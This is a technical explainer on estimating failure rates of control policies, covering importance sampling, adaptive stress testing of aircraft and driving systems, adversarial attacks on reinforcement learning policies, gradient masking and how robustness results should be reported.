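Testing dangerous conditions more often produces more failures than the policy would have in service. *Importance sampling* corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Let q(x) be the probability with which the evaluator chooses conditions x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure rate unchanged:

p = Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · f(x).

The right-hand side is an average over conditions drawn from q, in which each failure counts P(x)/q(x) times. The evaluator therefore draws n conditions from q, runs the policy once under each, and computes

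p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) Cᵢ, with w(x) = P(x)/q(x),

where Cᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives some chance to every condition in which the policy can fail.

For the tank, the evaluator might run 1,000 simulated hours and choose storms and power cuts 40% of the time each:

| Kind of hour | Share in service | Share in test | Weight | Expected overflows in test |
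|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 8 |
| Power cut | 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.0025 | 32 |
| Ordinary | 0.998 | 0.2 | 4.99 | 0 |

The test should produce about 40 overflows, which gives an estimate of 40 × 0.0025 / 1,000 = 0.0001, the true rate. The estimate's standard error is about 15%. Random testing would need roughly 400,000 hours to be as precise.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate varies least when q(x) is proportional to P(x) times the square root of f(x). If two tracks are equally common but one is four times as likely to cause a failure, the evaluator should test that one twice as often. In practice, they draw a track at random and keep it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability.

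### A confident underestimate

Suppose the evaluator's predictor has never seen a power cut and rates it as harmless. The evaluator now chooses storms 80% of the time and draws the rest from other hours in their natural proportions, so a power cut comes up in only one run in 5,000. A test of 1,000 runs has about 16 overflows, all in storms, each with a weight of 0.001/0.8 = 0.00125. The estimate is

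16 × 0.00125 / 1,000 = 0.00002,

a fifth of the true rate. The standard error computed from these runs is about 0.000005, so the usual 95% interval goes from 0.00001 to 0.00003. Nothing in the results suggests that the true rate is 0.0001.

The estimate is still correct on average, but about 98.4% of such tests give an estimate that is too low. In the other 1.6%, one power cut causes an overflow. Its weight is 0.001/0.0002 = 5, which adds 0.005 to the estimate and makes it about 50 times too high.

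*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare outputs of language models, calls this problem *under-coverage* and warns that it can ruin an estimate even when the test produces many more failures than random sampling does. Finding many failures is therefore no evidence that the test has covered all of them.

Uesato and colleagues could check their coverage because their simulators took little compute. They measured the true failure rates by running five million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. An evaluator who can run that many doesn't need importance sampling. They also suggest running random tests alongside importance sampling and trusting the random results if they include several failures, but for the tank, 1,000 random hours would have only an 8% chance of including an overflow after a power cut. It would be more effective to reserve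 a minimum share of the test for every kind of condition that the plant's engineers can name, although this doesn't help with conditions that nobody thought of. If 5% of the 1,000 runs were reserved for power cuts, about four of those 50 would end in an overflow.

*Subset simulation*, which doesn't need a predictor, splits a rare failure into a series of less rare steps. The evaluator might find that the water passes 190 cm in a tenth of all hours and 195 cm in a tenth of those. Four such steps give a probability of one in 10,000. At each step, the computer generates new runs by slightly changing the runs that came closest to failure, so the method requires a measure of that closeness. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the policy failed, so they couldn't use this method.

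Subset simulation can miss failures too. If all the runs that pass 190 cm involve storms, small changes to them will hardly ever produce a power cut. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at any step can make the result badly wrong. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), engineers who test self-driving systems say that they already use similar techniques, but that scenarios with many variables remain a major limitation.

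### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that some failures are nearly always possible, such as an oncoming car swerving into another car at the last moment. A search that ignores probability will return many such failures.

The method trains an agent to choose the disturbances, such as gusts of wind or the manoeuvres of other vehicles. At each step the agent's reward is log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of disturbance x in state s. At the end it receives a bonus if the system failed, or otherwise a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, which measures how close the system came to failing, so that the agent can learn from near misses. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the step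 rewards add up to a higher total for a more probable sequence of disturbances. Suppose that either ten bursts of inflow, each with a probability of 0.5, or a single sensor fault with a probability of 0.0001 would flood a tank. The bursts have a total log probability of −6.9 and the fault has −9.2, so the agent receives a higher reward for the bursts, which are about ten times as likely.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X isn't a deep reinforcement learning policy, but the method could also be used on one because it needs no knowledge of the system's internals. The prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The search could return to any earlier situation by replaying the same seeds.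 A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

The search found a failure in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. In several failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond, so the instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three received conflicting messages and were told to climb at the same rate, so they never separated. The developers knew of this problem and were working on it.

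The 18% comes from encounters that started in positions likely to lead to a near collision, with the search then choosing the pilots' manoeuvres, so it is not a failure rate. The failure rates came from ordinary simulation of many more encounters. In one set of 75 million, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in 3.6 of every 10,000 encounters, compared with 4.4 for TCAS, the system it was meant to replace.

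A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. It found 28 paths on which ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, and 39 for the reverse, with each search starting from 2,700 encounters. Regulators could use this to check whether an update that improves a system's average performance has made it worse in particular situations.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cut in front of the truck while the search added errors to that vehicle's perceived position. Random errors made a simple textbook driving model crash in 40% of episodes but caused no collisions for the truck in 2,000 episodes. By the rule of three, this shows only that the truck's collision rate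 under these errors is below one in 667 episodes.

With adaptive stress testing, 94.6% of 300 episodes ended in a collision, but all of these followed a similar pattern. A second method trained a generative model several times, each time on the most dangerous error sequences found so far. Only about 3% of its episodes ended in a collision, but the collisions were more varied and much more likely to occur. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked in time. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner, and those five are probably more useful for repairing it than hundreds of similar, unlikely collisions.

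### Traffic that learns to be dangerous

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling on whole stretches of traffic. They built a traffic model from recordings of real drivers, in which each simulated vehicle picks one of 31 accelerations or a lane change to either side every tenth of a second, with the probabilities found in the recordings. A neural network learns when the most threatening vehicle near the tested car should do something dangerous, and with what probability. The other vehicles keep driving normally.

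To weight an episode, the natural probability of the manoeuvre at each step is divided by the probability used in the simulation, and these ratios are multiplied together. If real drivers would cut in at some moment with probability 0.001 and the network raises this to 0.2, a crash that follows counts as 1/200 of a crash. Steps at which the network doesn't interfere have a ratio of 1. This is essential, because a product of thousands of ratios that differ from 1 would vary so much that the estimate would be useless.

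Most moments in traffic carry no risk, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm has almost nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues removed these moments from the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment, in which the network only had to cause crashes, the method removed 99.3% of the steps. Training on the full data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took an average of 91,000 short drives in learned traffic, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. The researchers checked the result against 234 million drives in natural traffic. These included about 37 crashes, or 1.58 per ten million drives, so the check would reveal a large bias but not a small one. The learned traffic also gave an accurate crash rate for a second driving model without being retrained.

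When the network learned only from traffic it was controlling, crashes became much more frequent, but the weighted estimate was too low. This was under-coverage or something very similar. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the training data with a fixed rule for when to interfere.

They also drove a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 drives as they would have after more than 20 million in natural traffic. Nobody can drive 20 million test runs to check these estimates, so trusting them depends on the method having worked in simulation.

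The same research group now proposes this kind of test as half of an independent assessment of self-driving cars. The other half is a set of fixed scenarios, similar to a driving test. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which more than 90% of self-driving cars' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A test confined to extreme situations would therefore miss most crashes, although the figure doesn't show that ordinary conditions are more dangerous, since cars spend most of their time in them. When an ordinary situation that the test rarely samples does lead to a failure, that failure also has a very large weight in the estimate.

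### Simulator error

More simulated episodes reduce sampling error but do not correct errors in the simulator. Those errors can be in how often conditions occur, P(x), or in what happens under them, f(x).

If power cuts affect one hour in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the tank's true overflow rate is 0.00042, more than four times the estimate. The evaluator can correct for errors in P(x) without new simulations by recalculating the weights of the stored runs, and can report the failure rate for a range of plausible values. Errors in f(x) are harder to correct. If the real valve closes more slowly than the simulated one, the result of any run could be wrong.

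The aircraft studies show how much P(x) matters. ACAS X had a near collision in 0.017% of encounters in one simulated set and 1.9% in another, a hundredfold difference for nearly the same software. But it did better than TCAS in all three sets that Lee and colleagues list, by 17% to 54%, so the comparison was much less sensitive to the choice of encounters than the rate was.

The simulator had errors in f(x) that could exaggerate some risks and miss others. It left out the early warnings that alert pilots to nearby traffic, so it probably exaggerated the danger of sudden manoeuvres. It also modelled sensors as noiseless and pilots as always obeying after a fixed delay, so it couldn't reveal failures caused by noisy readings or slow pilots.

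Warner and colleagues assumed the largest sensor errors that a safety specification would allow, rather than measuring the truck's real ones. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe as the one they assumed. That may be too optimistic, because their method scores the error at each moment separately. It treats a position that is two metres off for several seconds as a long series of coincidences, although a single fault in a real sensor could cause it.

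Some simulated failures don't need to be reproduced outside the simulator. When three aircraft receive conflicting messages, the fault is in the software's logic, and the simulator ran the actual software. A failure that depends on friction, braking, sensor noise or delays needs a hardware test, at least if it contributes much to the estimated rate or would lead to an expensive redesign. For the tank, the engineers could recreate the storm with an imaginary brim 20 cm below the real one, so that a failure doesn't flood anything. In the test-track drives, the car's brakes and steering were real but the other vehicles weren't, so the drives are weak evidence that its sensors would detect real traffic.

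Recorded data are more useful for failures that depend on what other people do. Engineers can search traffic recordings for the manoeuvres that caused a simulated crash, or sensor logs for the error pattern that misled the truck. Replaying a recording against the policy works only for a short time, because the recorded drivers don't react when the policy drives differently from the original car.

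Hardware tests that only reproduce failures found in simulation can reveal false alarms, but not failures that the simulator missed. Some of the tests should therefore use conditions that the policy passed in simulation, including a few chosen at random. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) reports that the developers of ACAS X carried out two major rounds of flight tests with scripted encounters, followed by a nine-month evaluation in flights across the United States. The scripted flights were meant to expose problems in the design and the test methods, not to prove that the system met its safety requirements.

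A simulated failure rate can support choosing one policy over another or rejecting a policy that fails too often, but it is much weaker evidence that a policy will fail less than once in a million hours of service. If the real tank runs for 1,000 hours without an overflow, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one overflow per 333 hours, and any claim of a lower rate depends on the simulator being accurate.

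## Tuning the attackers and scoring the worst results

An attack can prove that a policy has a weakness, but it may also fail only because the attacker was poor. The *worst-case return*, the lowest average return found over all the attackers tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case, since a better attacker could lower it.

A learned attacker's performance depends heavily on its *hyperparameters*, the settings chosen before training starts. One of them is the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the network's weights.

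### 2,328 attackers for each method

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues published an evaluation of six methods for training policies to resist observation attacks, using three simulated robots. They used 2,328 learned attackers for each method, compared with 30 to 216 in earlier work. These included 432 Robust Sarsa attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 1,296 PA-AD attackers.

The attackers came from a *grid search*, which lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. For PA-AD, the grid had six learning rates for the actor, six for the critic, two activation functions, three sizes of exploration bonus and two limits on the size of an update. That makes 432 combinations, each with three seeds, out of 776 combinations across the three grids. Each attack then ran for 1,000 episodes.

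To measure how much the best settings differ between training methods, the researchers listed the strongest 5% of the PA-AD combinations against each method, about 22 of the 432. The lists had low *Jaccard similarity*, which is the number of entries that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists of 22 with four entries in common would score 4/40, or 0.1.

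Part of the mismatch may be chance. The paper doesn't report how much one method's list would change if the attackers were retrained with new seeds. If it changed a lot, the lists for two methods would differ even if the same settings suited both. Either way, the evaluator has to train many attackers against each policy.

The table gives the clean return followed by the worst-case return:

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
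|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

SA-Reg is SA-PPO's penalty on changes of action. RADIAL trains the policy on a pessimistic version of its usual objective. SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA alternate between training the policy and training an attacker against it. WocaR-RL learns a separate estimate of the return under attack. Advis, the researchers' own method, calculates such an estimate from experience already collected in ordinary training.

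WocaR-RL had the highest clean return on two of the three robots and the lowest worst-case return on all three.

Robust Sarsa, the oldest of the three attacks, did the most damage in 10 of the 18 cases. SA-RL did the most in seven and PA-AD in only one, although PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust Sarsa. PA-AD was clearly the strongest attack on Hopper and Walker2d in its developers' earlier comparison. Perhaps its advantage disappears once every attack gets a thorough search. But Andam and colleagues rewrote all the attacks for their own software library, so their PA-AD may differ from the original.

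Running only one kind of attack could have made a policy look more robust than it was. On Walker2d, the best of the 600 SA-RL attackers reduced the PA-ATLA policy's return to 4,701, while the best Robust Sarsa attacker reduced it to 1,624.

### The cost of the search

Testing all six methods on one robot took about 8,292 CPU-hours, or 1,382 per method. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), a companion paper with the same attacker counts, breaks the per-method total down into 935 hours for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust Sarsa. Robust Sarsa most often found the worst result and took an eighth of the computing time, so it is a sensible attack to run first.

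A machine with 64 processor cores could do 1,382 CPU-hours of work in about 22 hours. That is a short time to spend testing a policy that will run a chemical plant. But the tested policies were tiny networks, with two layers of 64 neurons, and the simulator was fast. If each simulated step took a hundred times as long, the same search would take three months.

A *random search* draws combinations at random and stops when the budget runs out. Andam and colleagues tried this with Robust Sarsa attacks on the PA-ATLA policies, using 7, 14, 28 and 56 combinations. None of the searches found a stronger attack than the grid of 144 did, though the larger searches came closer.

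How well a small search does depends on how rare the good settings are. If 5% of all combinations produce a strong attacker, the chance that 56 random draws miss every one of them is

0.95^56 ≈ 0.06.

If only 1% do, the chance of missing them all rises to 57%. An evaluator doesn't know the percentage in advance, but can track the worst return found so far. If it is still falling near the end of the search, the search was too short.

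Andam and colleagues also favour the grid because it adds no randomness to the evaluation. This is a minor advantage, since anyone can repeat a random search from a published seed.

### A score of −89

WocaR-RL's return on HalfCheetah fell from 5,666 to −89 without the weighted SA-Reg penalty that the method normally includes. The September evaluation left the penalty out to show each method's own contribution. When Andam and colleagues put an SA-Reg penalty back in the companion paper, the worst-case return rose from −89 to 4,397 on HalfCheetah, from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d, and from 596 to 1,151 on Hopper.

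The −89 is therefore good evidence that WocaR-RL gives little protection without the penalty, but we can't infer much from it about the complete method. The penalty also changes the ranking. WocaR-RL and RADIAL with the penalty both beat the Advis scores on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, so Advis keeps its lead only on Hopper.

### Held-out attackers

Andam and colleagues tested their own method, and they used the same attackers to choose policies and to score them. For each method, they trained policies with many hyperparameter settings and discarded those with a poor clean return. They tested the rest against 20 learned attackers and discarded the weak policies. Then they ran the full set of attackers on the remaining policies and reported the best policy. That policy may be more robust than the others, or these attackers may have failed to expose its weaknesses.

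Suppose 20 candidate policies are equally vulnerable, each with an average worst-case return of 1,000 over repeated evaluations. Luck in training the attackers gives individual results a standard deviation of 200. The best of the 20 results will be about 1,370 on average. Reporting this figure would overstate the chosen policy's robustness by more than a third.

The remedy is to train new attackers once the choice of policy is final and report their results. These *held-out attackers* should have new seeds and hyperparameter values outside the original grid, and at least one kind of attack should be new. Another team should preferably build them. They have to train against the chosen policy, because attackers trained against other candidates would only test it with transferred attacks.

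*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, compares a final attack of this kind to test data set aside for checking a finished model. Such data lose their value once they influence the design, so if the designers retrain the policy because a held-out attacker broke it, they need new attackers to test the next version.

All six methods went through the same selection procedure, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the individual scores, but an operator deciding whether a particular policy is safe enough needs the individual score.

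### The algorithm that trains the attacker

A large grid can still miss strong attackers if they all learn in the same way. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, trained SA-RL and PA-AD attackers with both SAC and PPO. Three of their results with SA-RL show how much this can matter:

| Tested policy | Clean return | Attacker trained with SAC | Attacker trained with PPO |
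|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, HalfCheetah | 10,985 | −51 | 936 |
| PPO with SA-Reg penalty, Walker2d | 4,323 | 293 | 4,101 |
| PPO, Hopper | 3,018 | 2,828 | 871 |

On Walker2d, an evaluator who used only the PPO attacker would report that the policy loses 5% of its return, but the SAC attacker reduces the return by 93%. PA-AD gave almost the same result on this policy, with returns of 281 under SAC and 3,967 under PPO, so the gap isn't peculiar to SA-RL. On Hopper, PPO is the stronger attacker, so an evaluator can't rely on SAC alone.

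Each figure comes from running one trained policy, the median of several seeds, for 20 episodes. That is a small sample, but the gaps are much larger than variation between episodes could explain. The paper doesn't investigate what causes the gaps.

In the September 2026 evaluation, all the SA-RL and PA-AD attackers (1,896 of the 2,328 attackers) trained with PPO. Some of the evaluation's worst-case returns could therefore be much too high, and training a few dozen attackers with SAC might reveal more than testing several hundred more combinations of PPO learning rates.

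### Hidden gradients

Attacks that follow the gradient fail when the gradient is useless, even if harmful observations lie well within the budget. This is called *gradient masking*. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways it can happen: the gradient may be too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction. Designers may cause it without knowing.

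Suppose the tank controller's software rounds the water level to the nearest 5 cm before passing it to the network, and the policy starts to close the valve at 180 cm. If the sensor reads 178 cm, the network receives 180 and closes the valve. A tiny change in the reading doesn't alter the rounded value, so the gradient is exactly zero and FGSM leaves the reading unchanged, whatever the budget. But a false reading of 177 cm rounds to 175, and the valve stays open. The rounding has made the controller more fragile, because an error of 1 cm has the effect of an error of 5 cm. An evaluator who used only FGSM would miss this and might conclude that the policy is immune to false readings.

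The 2018 paper used a similar staircase function to show that CLEVER, a tool that estimates how large a perturbation a network can withstand, fails in the same way and overestimates that size.

The attacker can get around the problem by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient and applying it only when testing the result, as in BPDA. Alternatively, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small random changes to the input and observing the output, as in SPSA. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recommends both techniques for defences that interfere with the gradient. SA-RL avoids the problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it never needs the policy's gradient.

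Rounding is an example of *shattered gradients*. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) repeats two other causes from earlier work, both of which can occur in a control policy. A policy that samples its actions at random gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker should average over many samples. The gradient can also vanish or explode inside the network. For instance, if the policy's output is far beyond the point where the valve is fully open, small changes to the input may have no visible effect on the valve.

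An attack can also miss weaknesses because of where it starts. The search for the largest change of action, for example, needs random noise to get started. Andam and colleagues found that the original software for SA-Reg scaled this noise wrongly, so the search hardly moved when the budget was small. Most later software in the field builds on that code and has the same error. In their tests, a single step of a different search method estimated the largest change better than ten steps of the usual one. This error affected training, but a similar one in an evaluation would make policies look more robust than they are.

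### Warning signs

Some results make sense only if the attack's search failed. Most of the following signs of this come from research on image classifiers, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* collects several of them.

- A one-step attack beats an attack that takes many steps. The longer search has more chances to find a harmful observation, so it has probably got stuck.
- A larger budget does less harm. An attacker who may shift the level reading by 2 cm can also shift it by 1 cm, so the larger budget should never be worse for the attacker.
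- A transferred attack, or another black-box attack, beats a white-box attack. Knowing the weights should not be a disadvantage.
- An attacker with an unlimited budget still fails. For the tank, such an attacker could report an empty tank for the whole hour, and a policy that responds to its sensor at all should flood the building.
- Random changes succeed where the gradient attack fails.
- The attack raises the return. In the experiments by Nakanishi and colleagues, a PPO policy for Hopper had a clean return of 3,018, but 3,569 under a PGD attack on its estimate of the state value V.

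The September 2026 evaluation mostly passes the test with larger budgets, which lowered returns in every case but one. Under Robust Sarsa attacks on Hopper, the Advis policy's return fell from 2,006 at a budget of 0.05 to 1,613 at 0.075 and 1,116 at 0.1. In the exception, RADIAL's return on HalfCheetah rose by less than one point, well within the noise.

These signs need some care with policies that act over time. Most gradient attacks try to change the current action and affect the return only indirectly. In the voltage-control study, for example, FGSM's larger effect on the reward doesn't prove that PGD was stuck. The evaluator should first check which attack did better on their shared objective, such as changing the action as much as possible. Similarly, SA-RL often beats white-box attacks that don't plan ahead, but this isn't evidence of hidden gradients.

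It is more worrying when a learned attacker does less damage than PGD, because a learned attacker should do at least as well as an attack that ignores the future. On HalfCheetah, one of the policies trained by Nakanishi and colleagues kept a return of at least 5,216 against all four learned attackers, but PGD reduced it to 4,647. Even the strongest learned attacker therefore fell at least 569 points short of the damage that was possible.

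A policy that shows none of the known signs of gradient masking may still have it. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) ran several of these checks on an image classifier and concluded that the model was "truly robust", but *Guidance Through Surrogate* objects that the known signs are not a complete list. Gradient masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for measuring its extent instead of only checking whether it is present. Comparing attacks that use the policy's gradients with attacks that don't can provide further evidence. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL's return was 4,028 under Robust Sarsa, which uses them, and 4,037 under SA-RL, which doesn't, so hidden gradients are an unlikely explanation for RADIAL's good score there.

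### Adaptive attacks

An *adaptive attack* is one designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works and no restriction except the threat model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack succeeds. Nobody can try every attack, so the best evidence is that competent people tried hard to break this defence and failed. Standard attacks with default settings are not enough, since their developers tuned them against older defences.

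Suppose the designers of the tank controller add a filter that averages the last five level readings. They test it with an old attack that makes the reading 2 cm too high one second and 2 cm too low the next. The filter reduces the error to 0.4 cm, and the overflows stop. But an attacker who knows about the filter can keep the reading 2 cm too low for five seconds, which makes the average 2 cm too low as well. The filter still helps against an attacker who can interfere only once, but the test with the old attack would have suggested that it helps against every attacker.

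A learned attacker can discover this trick by itself if it trains against the complete system and its input includes the readings stored in the filter. An evaluator who attacks the network without the filter, the alarm and the fallback controller is testing a different system from the one that will be deployed.

Carlini and colleagues also reject tests in which the attacker is unaware of the defence. They regard a defence's success against such an attacker as a bare minimum that gives no reason to expect success against others. An earlier paper from their group used this weak attacker to show that some defences failed even against it. They regret not making this purpose explicit, because other researchers later cited the paper to justify testing against such attackers.

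The defender may keep some things secret, just as a cryptographic method is public but its key is not. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker shouldn't be able to work it out by querying the system. Fresh random noise added to every reading meets both conditions. A fixed offset added to every valve command doesn't, because an attacker could find it by comparing expected and observed settings.

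### Mean, worst case and CVaR

An evaluator with thousands of results for one policy has to reduce them to a few numbers. Suppose ten attackers test two policies. Policy A has a return of 3,000 against nine of them and 100 against the tenth. Policy B has a return of 2,400 against all ten.

*CVaR* at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of the attackers. If the returns in ascending order are r₁ to rₙ and k = αn, then

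CVaR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / k.

At 10%, only the strongest of the ten attackers counts. The *interquartile mean* is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Score | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2,710 | 2,400 |
| Interquartile mean | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| CVaR at 50% | 2,420 | 2,400 |
| CVaR at 20% | 1,550 | 2,400 |
| CVaR at 10% | 100 | 2,400 |
| Worst case | 100 | 2,400 |

The mean favours A, while the worst case and CVaR at 10% favour B. B is clearly the better choice against a deliberate attacker, because anyone who finds the tenth attack will use it every time. Andam and colleagues found a real case of this among five policies that faced 432 PA-AD attacks. Some attacks completely broke the policy that ranked first by both mean and median, but none broke one of the policies ranked below it.

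The level α can change the ranking too. On Walker2d, Advis had a better CVaR than SA-Reg for α up to 2% and a worse one above that. The paper suggests a small α for safety-critical uses and a larger one where performance against a broad range of attackers matters.

Adding weak attackers can raise CVaR even though the policy hasn't changed, but it can't raise the worst-case return. Suppose the evaluator adds ten weak attackers, and policy A has a return of 3,000 against each. CVaR at 10% now averages the worst two of 20 results and rises from 100 to 1,550. A grid full of bad attacker settings has the same effect. Because the evaluator chose the attackers, the worst 1% of them doesn't correspond to a 1% chance of anything. The worst case should come first in a deployment decision, but CVaR is useful for comparing policies that faced the same search and for checking that a low worst-case return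 isn't a single odd result.

The minimum is a biased estimate because the lowest of many noisy averages is usually too low. If returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000, an average over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 32. Among 2,328 equally strong attackers, the lowest average would be about 110 points below the true value by chance. The evaluator can remove this bias by running the strongest attacker again on new episodes and reporting the second result.

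How the evaluator averages the episodes matters more. Andam and colleagues take the lowest result over all attackers, but each result is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of an attack's episodes. If an attack floods the tank in 200 episodes out of 1,000 and does no harm in the others, the mean excludes all 200 floods. Their worst-case return therefore reflects the strongest attacker, even if only one is that strong, but it can miss failures that are rare within an attack. The score for Advis on Walker2d is 2,155 with a standard deviation of 1,463, so many episodes probably scored much lower. For a safety test, the evaluator should report how often each attack caused the failure, or at least the average of its worst episodes.

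The best attack can also depend on the starting conditions. Suppose one attacker always causes a flood in a storm and never in calm weather, while another does the reverse. If half the episodes have storms, each attacker floods the tank in half of all episodes, but a real attacker can see the weather and choose the attack that works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends taking the best attack for each input before averaging, which gives a failure rate of 100% in this example. Doing this for a policy requires several episodes for each starting condition, so that luck in a single episode doesn't determine which attack counts as best.

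### What a report must disclose

According to Andam and colleagues, earlier papers often left out both the range of settings they searched and the settings they finally used. Without these, a reader can't tell a robust policy from a weak search. The software library they released with the evaluation saves the configuration of the policy and the attack, all the seeds and the return of every single episode. A report on a policy meant for a high-stakes use should publish at least that much, along with the following:

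- The search space: every kind of attack, every hyperparameter with the values tried, and the algorithm that trained each attacker.
- The computing effort, both in processor hours and in simulated steps per attacker, so that readers can compare it with what a real attacker could afford.
- The seeds, with those used to choose the policy listed separately from those of the held-out attackers.
- The attacks that failed, including the ones that never learned anything.
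- The worst return found after 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers.
- The defences that the attackers knew about, and the parts of the finished system that were missing from the test.

Readers can't interpret CVaR unless evaluators report the failed attacks along with the successful ones. The next evaluator can also use the failed attacks to see what has already been tried. If 400 SA-RL attackers learned nothing because their learning rate was too high, the real search was much smaller than the total number of attackers suggests.

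## Comparing the vulnerability of different training algorithms

An operator choosing between DQN, A2C and PPO to train a controller would want to know which algorithm produces the policies that are hardest to attack. Researchers have compared algorithms since 2017, but their rankings contradict each other. One possible reason is that vulnerability depends mainly on the individual trained policy. If it depended mainly on the algorithm, policies trained with the same algorithm from different seeds should be about equally vulnerable, and policies trained with different algorithms should differ more. Most published comparisons tested only one to three policies per algorithm, which is too few to check this well.

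### Rankings that contradict each other

*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* compared DQN with A3C, the asynchronous original of A2C, and with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that also limits the size of each update. All the policies had the same network design. FGSM harmed the DQN policies more than the others, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The researchers trained five policies for each combination of game and algorithm but attacked only those that reached at least 80% of the best score, up to three per combination, which left only one A3C policy for Seaquest.

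*Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) compared A2C with PPO on Atari games. Pretrained policies from a public collection played normally for the first half of the test, then had every image attacked with FGSM in the second half. A2C lost fewer points than PPO compared with an undisturbed run, but PPO's normal scores were higher in every game, so it had more points to lose. When the attacks hit only randomly chosen images, PPO tended to score higher than A2C, though the difference was clear only in Pong. Because the policies were already trained, the study's ten random seeds can only have varied the test.

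The ranking can also change from one task to the next. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, nudged simulated robots slightly in the middle of a run and counted how often they then fell or broke another safety rule. These attacks changed the robot's true position and speed, and left its sensors alone. A search method called Bayesian optimisation used the results so far to choose the next nudge. The table shows the share of simulations that ended in a failure:

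| Robot | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2.18% | 5.27% |
| HalfCheetah | 9.43% | 4.68% |
| Ant | 1.26% | 11.78% |

A2C failed twice as often as PPO on HalfCheetah and about a ninth as often on Ant. On Hopper, the ranking depended on the search method. The A2C policy failed more often than the PPO policy under random nudges (1.29% against 0.41%) but less often under optimised nudges.

### Resilience and robustness

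*RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) proposed two measures for comparing the vulnerability of training algorithms. Both use *adversarial regret*, which is the return without interference minus the return under attack. *Resilience* is the smallest number of interventions that causes the largest possible regret. *Robustness* is the largest regret an attacker can cause with a limited number of interventions, so a higher figure means a less robust policy.

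To estimate them, they trained a DQN attacker to decide at each step whether to interfere. Its reward was the number of points the tested policy failed to score, minus one point for each intervention. They assumed that every intervention makes the policy take the action with the lowest estimated value. The attacker therefore never has to find a false observation that works, and the test measures only how well the policy recovers from wrong actions.

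The task was CartPole, in which the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It earns one point per step, up to 500. PPO2 is a version of PPO.

| | DQN | PPO2 | A2C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions for the largest regret | 6.95 | 7.72 | 8.71 |
| Points lost to that attacker | 491 | 490 | 488 |
| Points lost to five interventions | 462.5 | 268.2 | 224 |
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |

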